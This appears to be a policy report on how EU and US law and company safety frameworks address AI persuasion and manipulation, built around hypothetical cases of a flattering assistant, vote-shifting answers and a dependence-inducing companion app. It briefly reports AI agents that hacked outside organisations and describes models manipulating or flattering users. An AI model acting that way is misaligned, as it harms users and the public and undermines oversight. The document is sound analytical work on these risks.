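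Meta must still obey the Act, but it can try to show the AI Office that it complies in some other way. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission has said providers of the most advanced models must address harmful manipulation, without limiting this to signatories. By refusing to sign, Meta avoided only the Code's particular method, including the measurable tiers.

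The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Enforcement of the EU AI Act's separate ban on certain manipulative systems began the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

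The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. MLex reported that more than 30 companies received them. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the topics included protecting models from theft, giving outside evaluators access, monitoring how people use released models, and copyright. Euractiv's article, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, doesn't mention manipulation. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under the Act, and some of these may have dealt with manipulation.

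In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents. The AI Office understandably began with break-ins, which have identifiable victims and dates. But a regulator that is unsure whether the law covers a hack will probably take a while to address something as gradual as manipulation.

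### Google's exploratory threshold

Google has gone further than OpenAI in saying how much capability would be too much. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) is organised around "critical capability levels", at which a model could raise the risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards.

A model reaches Google's level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do as they interact with it in certain high-stakes contexts. These changes must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

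Google tests for such levels before it first releases a new frontier model. It also sets an alert threshold below each level to allow time to prepare a response. If a model reaches the level itself, Google has to develop safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model to the public. But in the published definition, Google doesn't specify which contexts are high-stakes or how large a change must be to count as substantial.

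The answer would matter a great deal in Case B, because few people would call the shift in each person's vote substantial. A threshold for how strongly a model influences each person could miss a weak effect on a very large number of people, even though audience size is one of the main reasons to worry about models.

Google also classes manipulation as misuse, by which it means "threat actors" using a model to cause harm. That category fits a foreign government's propaganda campaign but not Case A, where the model flattered a man and nobody was misusing it. It also fits Case C poorly, since the company selling the app caused the harm.

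For a model that reaches the manipulation level, Google recommends protecting the weights from theft or tampering at security level 2+. The company does not recommend a higher level because it says the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Costly security measures would also slow innovation. The level is modest only compared with those Google recommends for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research. Google recommends the same 2+ for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks.

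The reasoning is sensible for theft. A group that stole a manipulative model would need time to build an audience, and journalists, platforms and governments could respond in the meantime. The reasoning is less reassuring for an assistant that millions of people already use. Slow harm gives society longer to react, but it is easier to miss, and people can't defend themselves against an influence they haven't noticed.

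### OpenAI drops persuasion and lists manipulation

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, made persuasion one of the risks the company tracked. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the highest level of persuasion risk, "Critical", described a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The level below described a model roughly as persuasive as someone who could change opinion across a whole country. OpenAI said at the time that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

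In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework (2025) tracks an ability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the ability, and the threat must be severe enough. The outcome must be impossible with the tools people had without frontier AI. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or nothing feasible could put it right.

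OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a much higher threshold than SB 53's. It said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but didn't say which criterion they failed. It also didn't make persuasion one of its "research categories," which cover abilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria.

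Severity and speed are the most likely reasons. Case B fails on severity because a changed election result can't be counted in deaths or dollars, however much it matters. Case C might pass if severe dependence counts as grave injury, since 50,000 people is well into the thousands. But the dependence took months to develop and treatment might help, so it would probably fail the last criterion. Mowshowitz thought this criterion was the only technical ground for leaving persuasion out. He traced it to Meta, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria.

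In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means: its rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on labelling the origin of digital content.

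Those measures help against a campaign that misuses ChatGPT. They do less about Case B, where voters ask the questions themselves and nobody breaks a rule. The rules for model behaviour do apply there and prohibit manipulating political views, but the 2025 framework no longer required OpenAI to test how persuasive a model was before releasing it.

Several critics thought OpenAI had its priorities wrong. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other research organisations, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was an example of the industry's "hubris" and ignored the danger to children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change "a mistake given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs" and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of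 the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, was troubled that companies might give a risk less priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it.

Mowshowitz made the most detailed criticism. He accepted that society and other teams at OpenAI should handle the milder forms of persuasion, and that it can be reasonable to leave out harms people can fix as they arise. But he objected that OpenAI was assuming persuasion would stay mild. A media literacy campaign wouldn't help much against a model that could convince almost anyone of almost anything, and it would be late to start measuring once such a model existed.

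An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn don't name, defended the change. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion, and said the risk was hard to evaluate before release and more "amorphous" than help with a chemical attack. This is a serious point, because a developer can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents without making it much worse at other things, but winning over a voter takes skills similar to those of a good tutor. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and few people would want a developer to remove that ability.

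Still, the defence is a better reason not to block releases than to stop testing. OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category, as it did with nuclear and radiological risks, which it also finds hard to study. That would have committed it to further research but not to a limit. Mowshowitz would at least have preferred this to dropping persuasion altogether.

After California passed SB 53, OpenAI again listed manipulation as a risk, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document is both OpenAI's published framework under that law and the public summary of the framework it owes under the EU Code. It lists cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as systemic risks, the same four as in the Code. Its definition of systemic risk includes a version of California's single-incident test but is not limited to it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't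 cover manipulation as such, so OpenAI almost certainly included manipulation because of the Code.

OpenAI kept its 2025 position. It retained the Preparedness Framework, which had left persuasion out, as its own account of the most serious risks. It wrote the new document, which lists manipulation, for regulators and described it as a way to meet baseline legal requirements.

OpenAI also narrowed the definition. The Code's version refers to strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs, while OpenAI's mentions only behaviour. OpenAI also leaves out high-stakes decision-makers, personalised targeting and long conversations in which people don't notice the influence. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and "other coordinated campaigns". These don't strictly exclude anything else, but they all involve somebody organising the manipulation. A developer following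 the Code would have good reason to study how a model affects users over months of ordinary conversation, whereas one working from OpenAI's examples would mostly look for propagandists.

OpenAI sets out three tiers for each of the other three risks and describes what a model at each tier can do. For harmful manipulation, it writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially, but it doesn't set out any tiers. It also doesn't estimate the probability and severity of the harm, though it does for the other risks. OpenAI says that it is still at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing the model beforehand.

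This is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers for manipulation and estimate the risk. Signatories must also give the AI Office an unredacted version of their framework, so OpenAI may have given it more than it published. But OpenAI would have little reason to call its approach "exploratory" if it had working tiers.

### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Before the EU finished its Code, few developers treated persuasion as a severe risk. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that the frameworks of OpenAI's rivals left it out, and regretted that OpenAI, the one company to include it, had stopped. Anthropic and xAI have since signed the Code's safety chapter, which requires them to set tiers for manipulation. Meta has not accepted this duty, and OpenAI adapted Meta's requirement that harm be instant or irreparable, which makes persuasion less likely to be treated as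 a severe risk.

The Code therefore seems to have done more than developers' own judgement to change what they formally promise. Voluntary frameworks are easy to revise, and OpenAI dropped a risk it had tracked since 2023 just by issuing a new version of its framework. A signatory can also withdraw from the Code, but it would then have to show the AI Office that it meets the Act's requirements in some other way.

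### The Berkeley thresholds

If developers struggle to write a threshold for manipulation, outside researchers might do it for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the points at which severe risks would become intolerable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, proposed such thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including persuasion and manipulation, in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*.

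They defined intolerable risk broadly, including "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms", and warned that focusing too narrowly on dramatic misuse would leave out slower damage, such as the decline of democratic norms. Their concerns about persuasion were propaganda, loss of individual autonomy and recruitment into extremist movements.

The thresholds they recommended are much narrower. The first is crossed when AI-assisted attacks outpace existing methods of extracting sensitive information or cloning identities for successful fraud. The second is crossed when a model produces misinformation that causes immediate severe harm, which faster spread could make worse. The earlier fraud case, in which AI agents posed as bank staff, could cross the first. Cases A, B and C would cross neither, because the assistant in Case B spread no misinformation and the harm in the other two cases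 took months.

Raman and colleagues ran into the same difficulty as the companies. They described the slow damage to a society's beliefs, but the thresholds they wrote were for theft and sudden harm. They also gave no figures. An example of how a developer might make the misinformation threshold more precise refers to reach rising by "x%" and engagement passing "y%", with the numbers left to the developer or regulator.

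They would probably accept much of this criticism. They called for "good, not perfect" thresholds, set cautiously while evidence is limited, and said that crossing one need not always stop a release and might only lead to closer management of the risk. That makes a rough threshold more useful, because a company that wrongly decides its model is too persuasive has to run more tests but doesn't lose the product.

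### Whether listing the risk changes anything

The main objection to this approach is that listing manipulation as a severe risk changes little without a workable threshold. OpenAI hasn't defined a threshold for manipulation, so it can't find that a model has crossed one. Google has defined one, but so loosely that two careful teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed it. Meanwhile, a company can cite the list as evidence that it takes manipulation seriously, which may reassure people more than it should.

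Supporters reply that listing a risk forces companies to study it and report what they find. Much of the Code's procedure would be useful even without tiers, because it requires signatories to work out how manipulation could happen, test for it, let outsiders examine the model and watch what happens after release. Thresholds for other dangers also began as rough guesses, and companies are unlikely to develop good measurements for a risk they have no duty to assess. Google DeepMind has already run experiments on human participants to measure how manipulative its models are.

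OpenAI's case partly supports the reply. In 2025 the company considered persuasion outside the scope of its framework, and the Code required it to say publicly that it had no developed method for assessing manipulation. That admission is useful to a regulator, but it is a small result for such an elaborate procedure. The fuller reports go to the AI Office, so the public learns only what companies and officials choose to release.

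Published commitments may also have some legal force outside Europe. Under California's SB 53, large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and a company that broke a public promise to test for manipulation might also face a deception claim under consumer law. It is doubtful that California could enforce a promise about a risk the statute doesn't cover. The prospect of enforcement also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, which may be part of why OpenAI published so little on manipulation.

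For now, the reply is right that listing manipulation gives developers a duty to investigate it, but the objection is right that this does little to limit what they can release. The AI Office could narrow that gap without new legislation by asking each signatory for its manipulation tiers, the tests behind them and the results for its latest model, and by treating a missing answer as it would one about cyberattacks or weapons. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that the office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers, and such a request would be a reasonable way to begin one about manipulation.

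## The case for separate rules based on practice and reach

A third group thinks AI persuasion can harm society as well as the people in the conversation. They would base a company's legal duties on what it does to influence users and how many people it reaches, rather than on injury to consumers or the number of deaths. The European Union already has a rule of each kind. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, however small the company that uses them. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

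### Harm to people who were never in the conversation

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that often misidentifies people of colour. A man it wrongly flags suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the harm to everyone it misidentifies. Everyone, including people the system never scanned, shares an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and societal harm is damage to that interest.

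In these terms, the shopping assistant that cost 10 million users $4 a month each did collective harm, and the FTC can add up their losses. Case B, in which an assistant shifts 10 million people's votes on a ballot measure by half a percentage point each, could also involve societal harm. A woman who has never used the assistant must live with the result and has an interest in her neighbours making up their own minds, but consumer law gives her no claim because she bought nothing from the company.

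The voters who did use the assistant are unlikely to complain on her behalf. Smuha gives three reasons why people in their position often don't complain: they may not know that anything happened, the harm to each may be too small to justify a lawsuit, and they may have accepted the practice in return for a service they like. Nobody can notice a shift of half a percentage point, and most of the 10 million probably found the assistant helpful.

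Many of the people who bear the harm never dealt with the company, so the legal problem remains even if, as a sceptic could say, a societal interest is only a large number of individual interests. A more serious difficulty is that Smuha defines harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest. If the assistant in Case B gave balanced answers, it is hard to say what the wrong was. The idea of societal harm helps a legislator see who is affected, but the legislator still has to define manipulation.

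Noam Kolt (2024) adds an economic argument in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. Companies that build AI systems don't bear the harm that is spread thinly across society, so they have little incentive to install adequate safeguards. Economists call such harm an externality, as with pollution. Suppose removing a model's political slant would cost its developer $10 million in retraining and lost users. The benefit would go to the public, and no customer would pay for it.

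Kolt warns that systems talking to millions of people could subtly manipulate a society's values. The "black swans" in his title are sudden, extreme events such as the 2008 financial crisis. But the argument about costs seems stronger for slow harm, because a company that causes a sudden disaster can at least expect to be sued.

Environmental law has long dealt with harms of this kind, and Smuha proposes borrowing from it. In the EU, anyone planning a project likely to have significant environmental effects must assess them first, and the public can comment. A European agency collects independent information on the state of the environment. People can request information from the authorities and challenge some decisions in court without proving that they were personally harmed.

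For AI, Smuha recommends published impact assessments, a body that monitors effects on society, and similar rights for the public. She concedes these effects are harder to measure than an oil spill, but she thinks regulators can break even an abstract interest into parts they can track, as existing indices do for the rule of law. For elections, regulators might track how often an assistant gives different answers to supporters of different parties.

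### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, search engines and similar services, contains some of what Smuha wanted. Once a platform or search engine averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, the European Commission can designate it "very large". The company must then assess the risks its service creates, take steps to reduce them, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. The risks include negative effects on elections, civic discourse and users' mental well-being. These duties apply even if nobody has shown that a user was injured or that any content was illegal.

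Audience size is a sensible trigger because even a rare fault harms many people if the audience is large enough. If an assistant feeds a delusion in one user out of every 100,000, an app with 2 million users harms 20 people. At ChatGPT's size in the EU, the same fault would harm about 1,600.

The Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and the gaming platform Roblox under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, and the companies have until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service covered by these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. As of early December 2026 the extra duties had not begun, so it is too early to say whether they will change ChatGPT.

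The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, describing it as a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to users' queries, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI declared 159.1 million EU users for the search function alone. But ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching, and it is unsettled how far the new duties cover those conversations.

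Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think there is a case that the DSA covers ChatGPT's chat function, because a company must assess its service's "related systems" and the chat function could be one. Before the designation, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argued in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it is offline, because it answers the same kinds of questions from what it learned in training. They also wanted the Commission to treat ChatGPT partly as a platform, since users can build custom versions of it.

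The dispute matters for manipulation because a narrow reading would probably leave out the conversations in which manipulation is most personal. ChatGPT searches the web for about 46% of queries, according to a figure Lorente and Gardhouse cite. A question about a ballot measure probably triggers a search, but a conversation about whether the user is a genius probably doesn't.

The search engine label could also let OpenAI avoid the DSA's ban on designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), notes that this ban applies to online platforms. The ban may not cover a service that the Commission has designated only as a search engine.

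Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that, on a broad reading, the risk assessment could cover training data, the ranking of outputs, and how ChatGPT selects and cites sources. It must also cover advertising, which OpenAI announced for ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks before the designation. The company will also have to publish a repository of the ads. Advertising gives the maker of an assistant a new motive to steer its users, so the duties on advertising may be among the more useful ones.

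Researchers who pass a vetting process can request data to study these risks and check whether OpenAI's measures are adequate. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. Such data is useful for studying a social network, where many posts are public, but much less useful for studying a chatbot, where nearly all conversations are private.

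### The ban in Article 5

The DSA requires large services to manage risks, whereas Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits particular practices outright. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act.

The law firm page Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the ban on manipulation. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

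- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones;
- the aim or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes significant harm to a person or group, or is reasonably likely to.

The conditions don't include a minimum number of users, a purchase or a false statement. The system can distort the behaviour of a group, and the harm can fall on a group, including people who never used the system. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025) likewise lists distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons" among the main components of the ban.

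This is broader than the Commission's original 2021 proposal. Smuha criticised that draft because its ban required individual harm, particularly physical or psychological harm, and so left out harm to society. The final text requires only "significant harm" and doesn't limit the kind. The harm must still be to a person or a group, so a regulator could act against damage to an election only by explaining whom it harmed and how.

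The Act's most helpful wording on harm that builds up is in *Recital 29* of its preamble, which refers to "harms that may be accumulated over time" in a passage about systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. A neighbouring part of Article 5 bans those systems. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a rule of its own. The guidelines aren't binding either, and regulators have to assess each case on its facts, according to *Prohibited practices* by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur).

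Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates but doubts that it will prevent the kind that long chatbot conversations cause. An investigator would have to work out when encouragement became manipulation and which decision it changed. This may sometimes be possible. Krook mentions a British coroner who found that an AI recommendation system had contributed to a teenager's death, after Instagram and Pinterest had shown the teenager a lot of self-harm material. But the coroner had a death to investigate, and most gradual harm gives officials no such reason to start an investigation.

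Some American states, including California and New York, have passed narrower laws that cover only companion chatbots.

### Cases A, B and C under the two European rules

The DSA suits Case B best. Suppose at least 45 million of the assistant's 100 million users live in the EU and the Commission has designated it. The company then has to examine the assistant's effect on elections, even if everything the assistant tells voters is true. It might test whether answers about the measure lean to one side and, if they do, change how the assistant chooses its sources. The company can begin this examination before settling whether the influence counts as manipulation, but it would have to settle that before deciding what to change, since an assistant that moved votes through balanced answers may need no correction.

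Article 5 helps little in Case B. Balanced answers aren't a manipulative technique, though playing on each voter's fears might be. In that case the article's reference to groups would help, because nobody could tell which 50,000 or so of the 10 million had changed their votes. But the regulator would still need to identify a significant harm, and a changed vote isn't obviously one. The EU also has a regulation on political advertising, but Kommerskollegium points out that it covers only advertising, and nobody paid for these answers.

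Article 5 is more promising in Case C, where a company tuned a companion app to bring people back and 50,000 users became severely dependent. The tuning was deliberate, which makes it easier to call the technique purposeful, and severe dependence is plausibly a significant harm even if it took months to develop. A regulator would have to show that particular features, such as messages that sound hurt when a user stays away, impaired people's ability to decide whether to keep using the app, not just that people enjoyed it too much.

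The Act's separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could help if many of the dependent users were children, but it is less clear whether the ban protects lonely adults. It refers to vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and the Act's examples of such situations are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority.

The DSA's extra duties probably miss the app in Case C. If it neither searches the web nor lets users publish anything, it is hard to classify as a search engine or a platform. An app whose users create characters for the public to chat with has a better chance of counting as a platform, but it would still need 45 million users in the EU. Even if all 50 million of the app's users lived there, it would exceed the threshold by only 5 million, and a service that shrinks can lose its designation. The Commission ended the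 adult site Stripchat's designation in May 2025, and the site's extra duties ended four months later, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*.

In Case A, the man who lost his savings on an imaginary discovery suffered a significant harm, and Article 5 protects even a single victim. The ban covers unintended distortion, but unless a technique is subliminal, it must be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive. It is doubtful that flattery which arose by accident in training meets this requirement. The case for applying the ban would be stronger if the company had discovered the flattery and kept it because users liked it.

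Under the DSA, one man's loss wouldn't prove that the company had failed in its duties. An assessment of risks to mental well-being should identify this sort of harm, but only if it covers conversations in which the assistant never searches the web.

### Vague risks and paper compliance

Even people who share this view's concerns have criticised the DSA as vague. Kommerskollegium accepts that the law recognises risks to civic discourse and elections, but objects that it sets no enforceable threshold for acting when people's judgement or democracy gradually erodes without anything illegal happening. Suppose an assessment finds that an assistant shifts votes by a tenth of a percentage point, and the company responds by adding a reminder to check other sources. The Commission may think this inadequate but has no figure to cite, and the company can't tell in advance whether it has done enough.

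Supporters can reply that a duty to look for a problem can be looser than a ban, and that regulators can fill in the details later. The Commission has already issued guidelines on how very large services should reduce risks to elections. It could also agree on a tolerable rate for a particular harm, then act when monitoring shows that the harm exceeds that rate. Kommerskollegium compares the situation with European chemicals law, which began with rules for individual substances and later moved to a system for managing exposure to many at once.

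The reply works better for dependence than for elections. A regulator could reasonably set a limit on how many of an app's users become severely dependent. An official limit on how far an assistant may change people's votes is much harder to imagine, and many people would object to it on free-speech grounds.

Another worry is that audits mostly produce paperwork. A company writes its own risk assessment and chooses its own remedies, and an auditor can confirm that it consulted experts, held meetings and adopted a policy without learning whether users are manipulated any less. The duty to give researchers data is the best answer, because outsiders can then test the company's account and ask questions it would prefer to avoid.

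However, researchers studying manipulation would need to see conversations, which contain some of the most private things people write. They might have to work with anonymised samples or with users who volunteer their chat histories. Volunteers may differ from the people most at risk, since someone who believes that a chatbot has recognised his genius may not want a stranger to read their conversations.

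There is also little proof that the DSA has reduced the harms it covers. Kommerskollegium cites company disclosures, academic research and official investigations as evidence that addictive design and similar risks exist. It mentions that the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 over a rewards scheme in the TikTok Lite app, focusing on potentially addictive design and its effects on minors. The proceedings show that regulators use the law, but not that users are better off. By comparison, the American states that settled with Meta in 2026 obtained specific changes to its products for teenagers, though nobody yet knows how much these will help.

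Supporters can fairly answer that outsiders would struggle to measure the harm without the data access the DSA provides. That is a good reason to keep the duties and collect better evidence, but a weaker reason to copy them elsewhere. A legislature that does copy them should decide beforehand what result would count as failure.

### Rules for a service and rules for a model

The DSA applies to services, but the abilities that worry people may come from a model that many services share. OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's designation doesn't cover other companies' apps that run on the same model. Suppose a developer licenses a model to 100 apps, each with 2 million different users in the EU. Together the apps reach 200 million people, more than four times the threshold, though each is far below it.

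One reply is that the EU regulates models separately, through the AI Act's systemic-risk duties and the Code of Practice. An assessment of the service can also cover what a company adds to the model later, such as advertising. Article 5 of the Act applies to apps of any size and binds companies that use a system as well as those that supply it.

These rules complement each other on paper but don't fully close the gap. The developer may see only its own tests, each app's operator may see only its own users, and Article 5 covers only influence that meets its conditions for manipulation. If the model gave all 200 million people slightly slanted answers about an election, perhaps no single company would have both the duty and the information to notice. A legislature could address this by counting a model's users across all the apps that run on it. Developers would then have to collect user numbers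 from their customers, which they couldn't do for models whose weights anyone can download.

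## The case for keeping the law out of persuasion

The rules described so far all require someone to decide when influence over another person's beliefs is wrongful. A fourth group would rather the government never made that decision. They argue that state power over persuasion is dangerous, even if AI persuasion does real harm. Separately, they argue that AI persuasion is much less of a threat than most people think.

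### The danger of official judgement

An official who punishes a company for distorting people's beliefs needs some idea of what those people would have believed without its influence. In Case B, an assistant shifted votes on a ballot measure without saying anything false. Regulators will tend to think that it informed voters if they favour the measure and that it manipulated them if they oppose it, and they cannot look up what the voters should have concluded. Officials also have a stake in the answer, because their jobs depend on what voters believe. Any power they create will pass to whoever wins the next election.

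California's law on election deepfakes, AB 2839, shows how regulating persuasion can go wrong. It punished realistic fake audio or video likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, and certain fakes likely to undermine confidence in an election's outcome, but not fakes that made a candidate look better or increased that confidence. The legislators may have had good motives, but they run for office themselves, and their law did more to protect candidates from attack than to keep voters from being deceived.

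In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, a TechFreedom paper, Barthold (2026) bases the constitutional version of this argument on Americans' right to receive ideas from any source and judge them for themselves, and on companies' right to editorial control. Barthold extends the right to editorial control to an AI company's choices about training data, the aims of training and the limits on what a model will say.

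### Why courts are hardest on laws about content

American courts apply their strictest test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that target speech because of its subject or message. They presume such a law is unconstitutional unless the government proves that it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. If a less restrictive measure would work, the legislature must use it instead. Courts are this strict because officials allowed to choose which topics or opinions to restrict could use that power to protect themselves.

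Courts apply a milder test to advertising and other commercial speech, and a milder one still to requirements that a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud or defamation, but a legislature can't add manipulation to those exceptions without persuasive evidence of a long tradition of restricting it.

Even a duty to report can fail the strict test. California required large social media companies to report twice a year whether and how they defined six categories of content, including disinformation, radicalisation and foreign political interference, and what they did about such content. The law didn't require them to remove anything. A lower court treated the reports as factual disclosures, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The judges reasoned that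 a company explaining what it counts as misinformation is giving an opinion on a contested political question, even if the report is called a transparency measure. They found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment and ordered the lower court to block it.

A month earlier, the same appeals court had blocked a California requirement that platforms assess the risk of their design exposing children to harmful but lawful content. The court held that this turned companies into "censors for the State", according to an article from AEI, a free-market think tank. A law that made AI developers assess and report on "harmful manipulation" would look rather similar. An American copy of the EU Code of Practice could therefore fail in court even if it never stopped a company from releasing a model.

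California's AB 2839 went further than reporting and let almost anyone who received a deceptive deepfake sue over it. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a case brought by political satirists. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and mentioned robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote. But he found that the law also caught satire and punished content that was only "reasonably likely" to do harm. He also found that California hadn't shown that defamation law, fact-checking and public education would be inadequate.

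The state argued that the law covered falsehoods meant to manipulate voters. Mendez answered that an intent to deceive and manipulate was not enough, because the Supreme Court has protected even some deliberate lies. He suggested narrower laws, such as one against false statements about when or where to vote, or one against falsehoods that actually cause voter interference or intimidation, but neither would cover Case B.

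Labels may not solve the problem. AB 2839 allowed satire that carried a disclaimer, but Mendez found that the required text would often fill the whole screen and "would kill the joke". Most state laws on political deepfakes require only disclosure, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), so this part of the ruling matters outside California, although it doesn't bind courts in other states. A small label on an ordinary campaign advertisement would also be easier to defend.

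Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that earlier in August 2025, Mendez had struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates close to elections. Particle.news reports that he relied only on platforms' immunity under Section 230, so the ruling has little bearing on free speech.

### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

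In those cases nobody doubted that the satirists and the social media company had a right to speak. It is less clear who is speaking when a chatbot writes a sentence that no person chose. Judge Anne Conway faced this question in May 2025 in Garcia v. Character Technologies, Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Courthouse News reports that she wanted the company to explain how its chatbots resembled media that the First Amendment already protects, not just assert that they did.

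Conway let the company invoke its users' right to receive chatbot output, and she did not hold that the output lacks protection. She could have returned to the question later, but the January 2026 settlement ended the case before she did so and before any appeals court reviewed her decision, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. The article also cites Walters, a defamation case in which the court treated a chatbot's output much as it would a publisher's speech.

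The law professor Eric Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called Conway's doubt plainly wrong because stringing words together is speech, and he thought the only open question was who the speaker was. FIRE, a free speech group, filed a brief arguing that Conway had broken with a tradition of protecting new media. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, wrote in March 2026 that the question was still unsettled but that many chatbot outputs are protected speech.

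The critics have the better argument, at least for political topics. A rule restricting what a chatbot may tell people about a ballot measure limits what they can read, even if no person wrote it. But treating the output as speech would not make the company immune from liability, since fraud is illegal even when it consists only of words.

These rulings could help explain why the catastrophe statutes cover only deaths, injuries and property damage. Exceptions to free speech usually require "specific or tangible harm" or a material benefit to the speaker, according to a precedent that Mendez cites. Fifty deaths or a billion-dollar loss is tangible, unlike a changed belief. SB 53 is also mainly a disclosure law, and a report on whether a model can help make a nerve agent is easier to defend as factual than a report on whether it distorts political opinion. This explanation is an inference from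 the case law, and it is unclear whether the drafters of SB 53 or the RAISE Act reasoned this way. They may simply have been worried about weapons and cyberattacks, and chosen deaths and financial losses because they are easy to count.

### Design, payment and hidden steering

Regulators might avoid the speech problem by leaving a chatbot's words alone and regulating how the product works. Conway relied on this distinction in Garcia, letting the product liability claims go ahead to the extent that they arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas or expressions in it. Goldman thinks the distinction is an illusion. He argues that nobody can explain what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does, and that its design is part of the developer's own expression. He cites an Illinois ruling rejecting claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive, partly on the ground that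 speech keeps its protection even when it strongly affects people.

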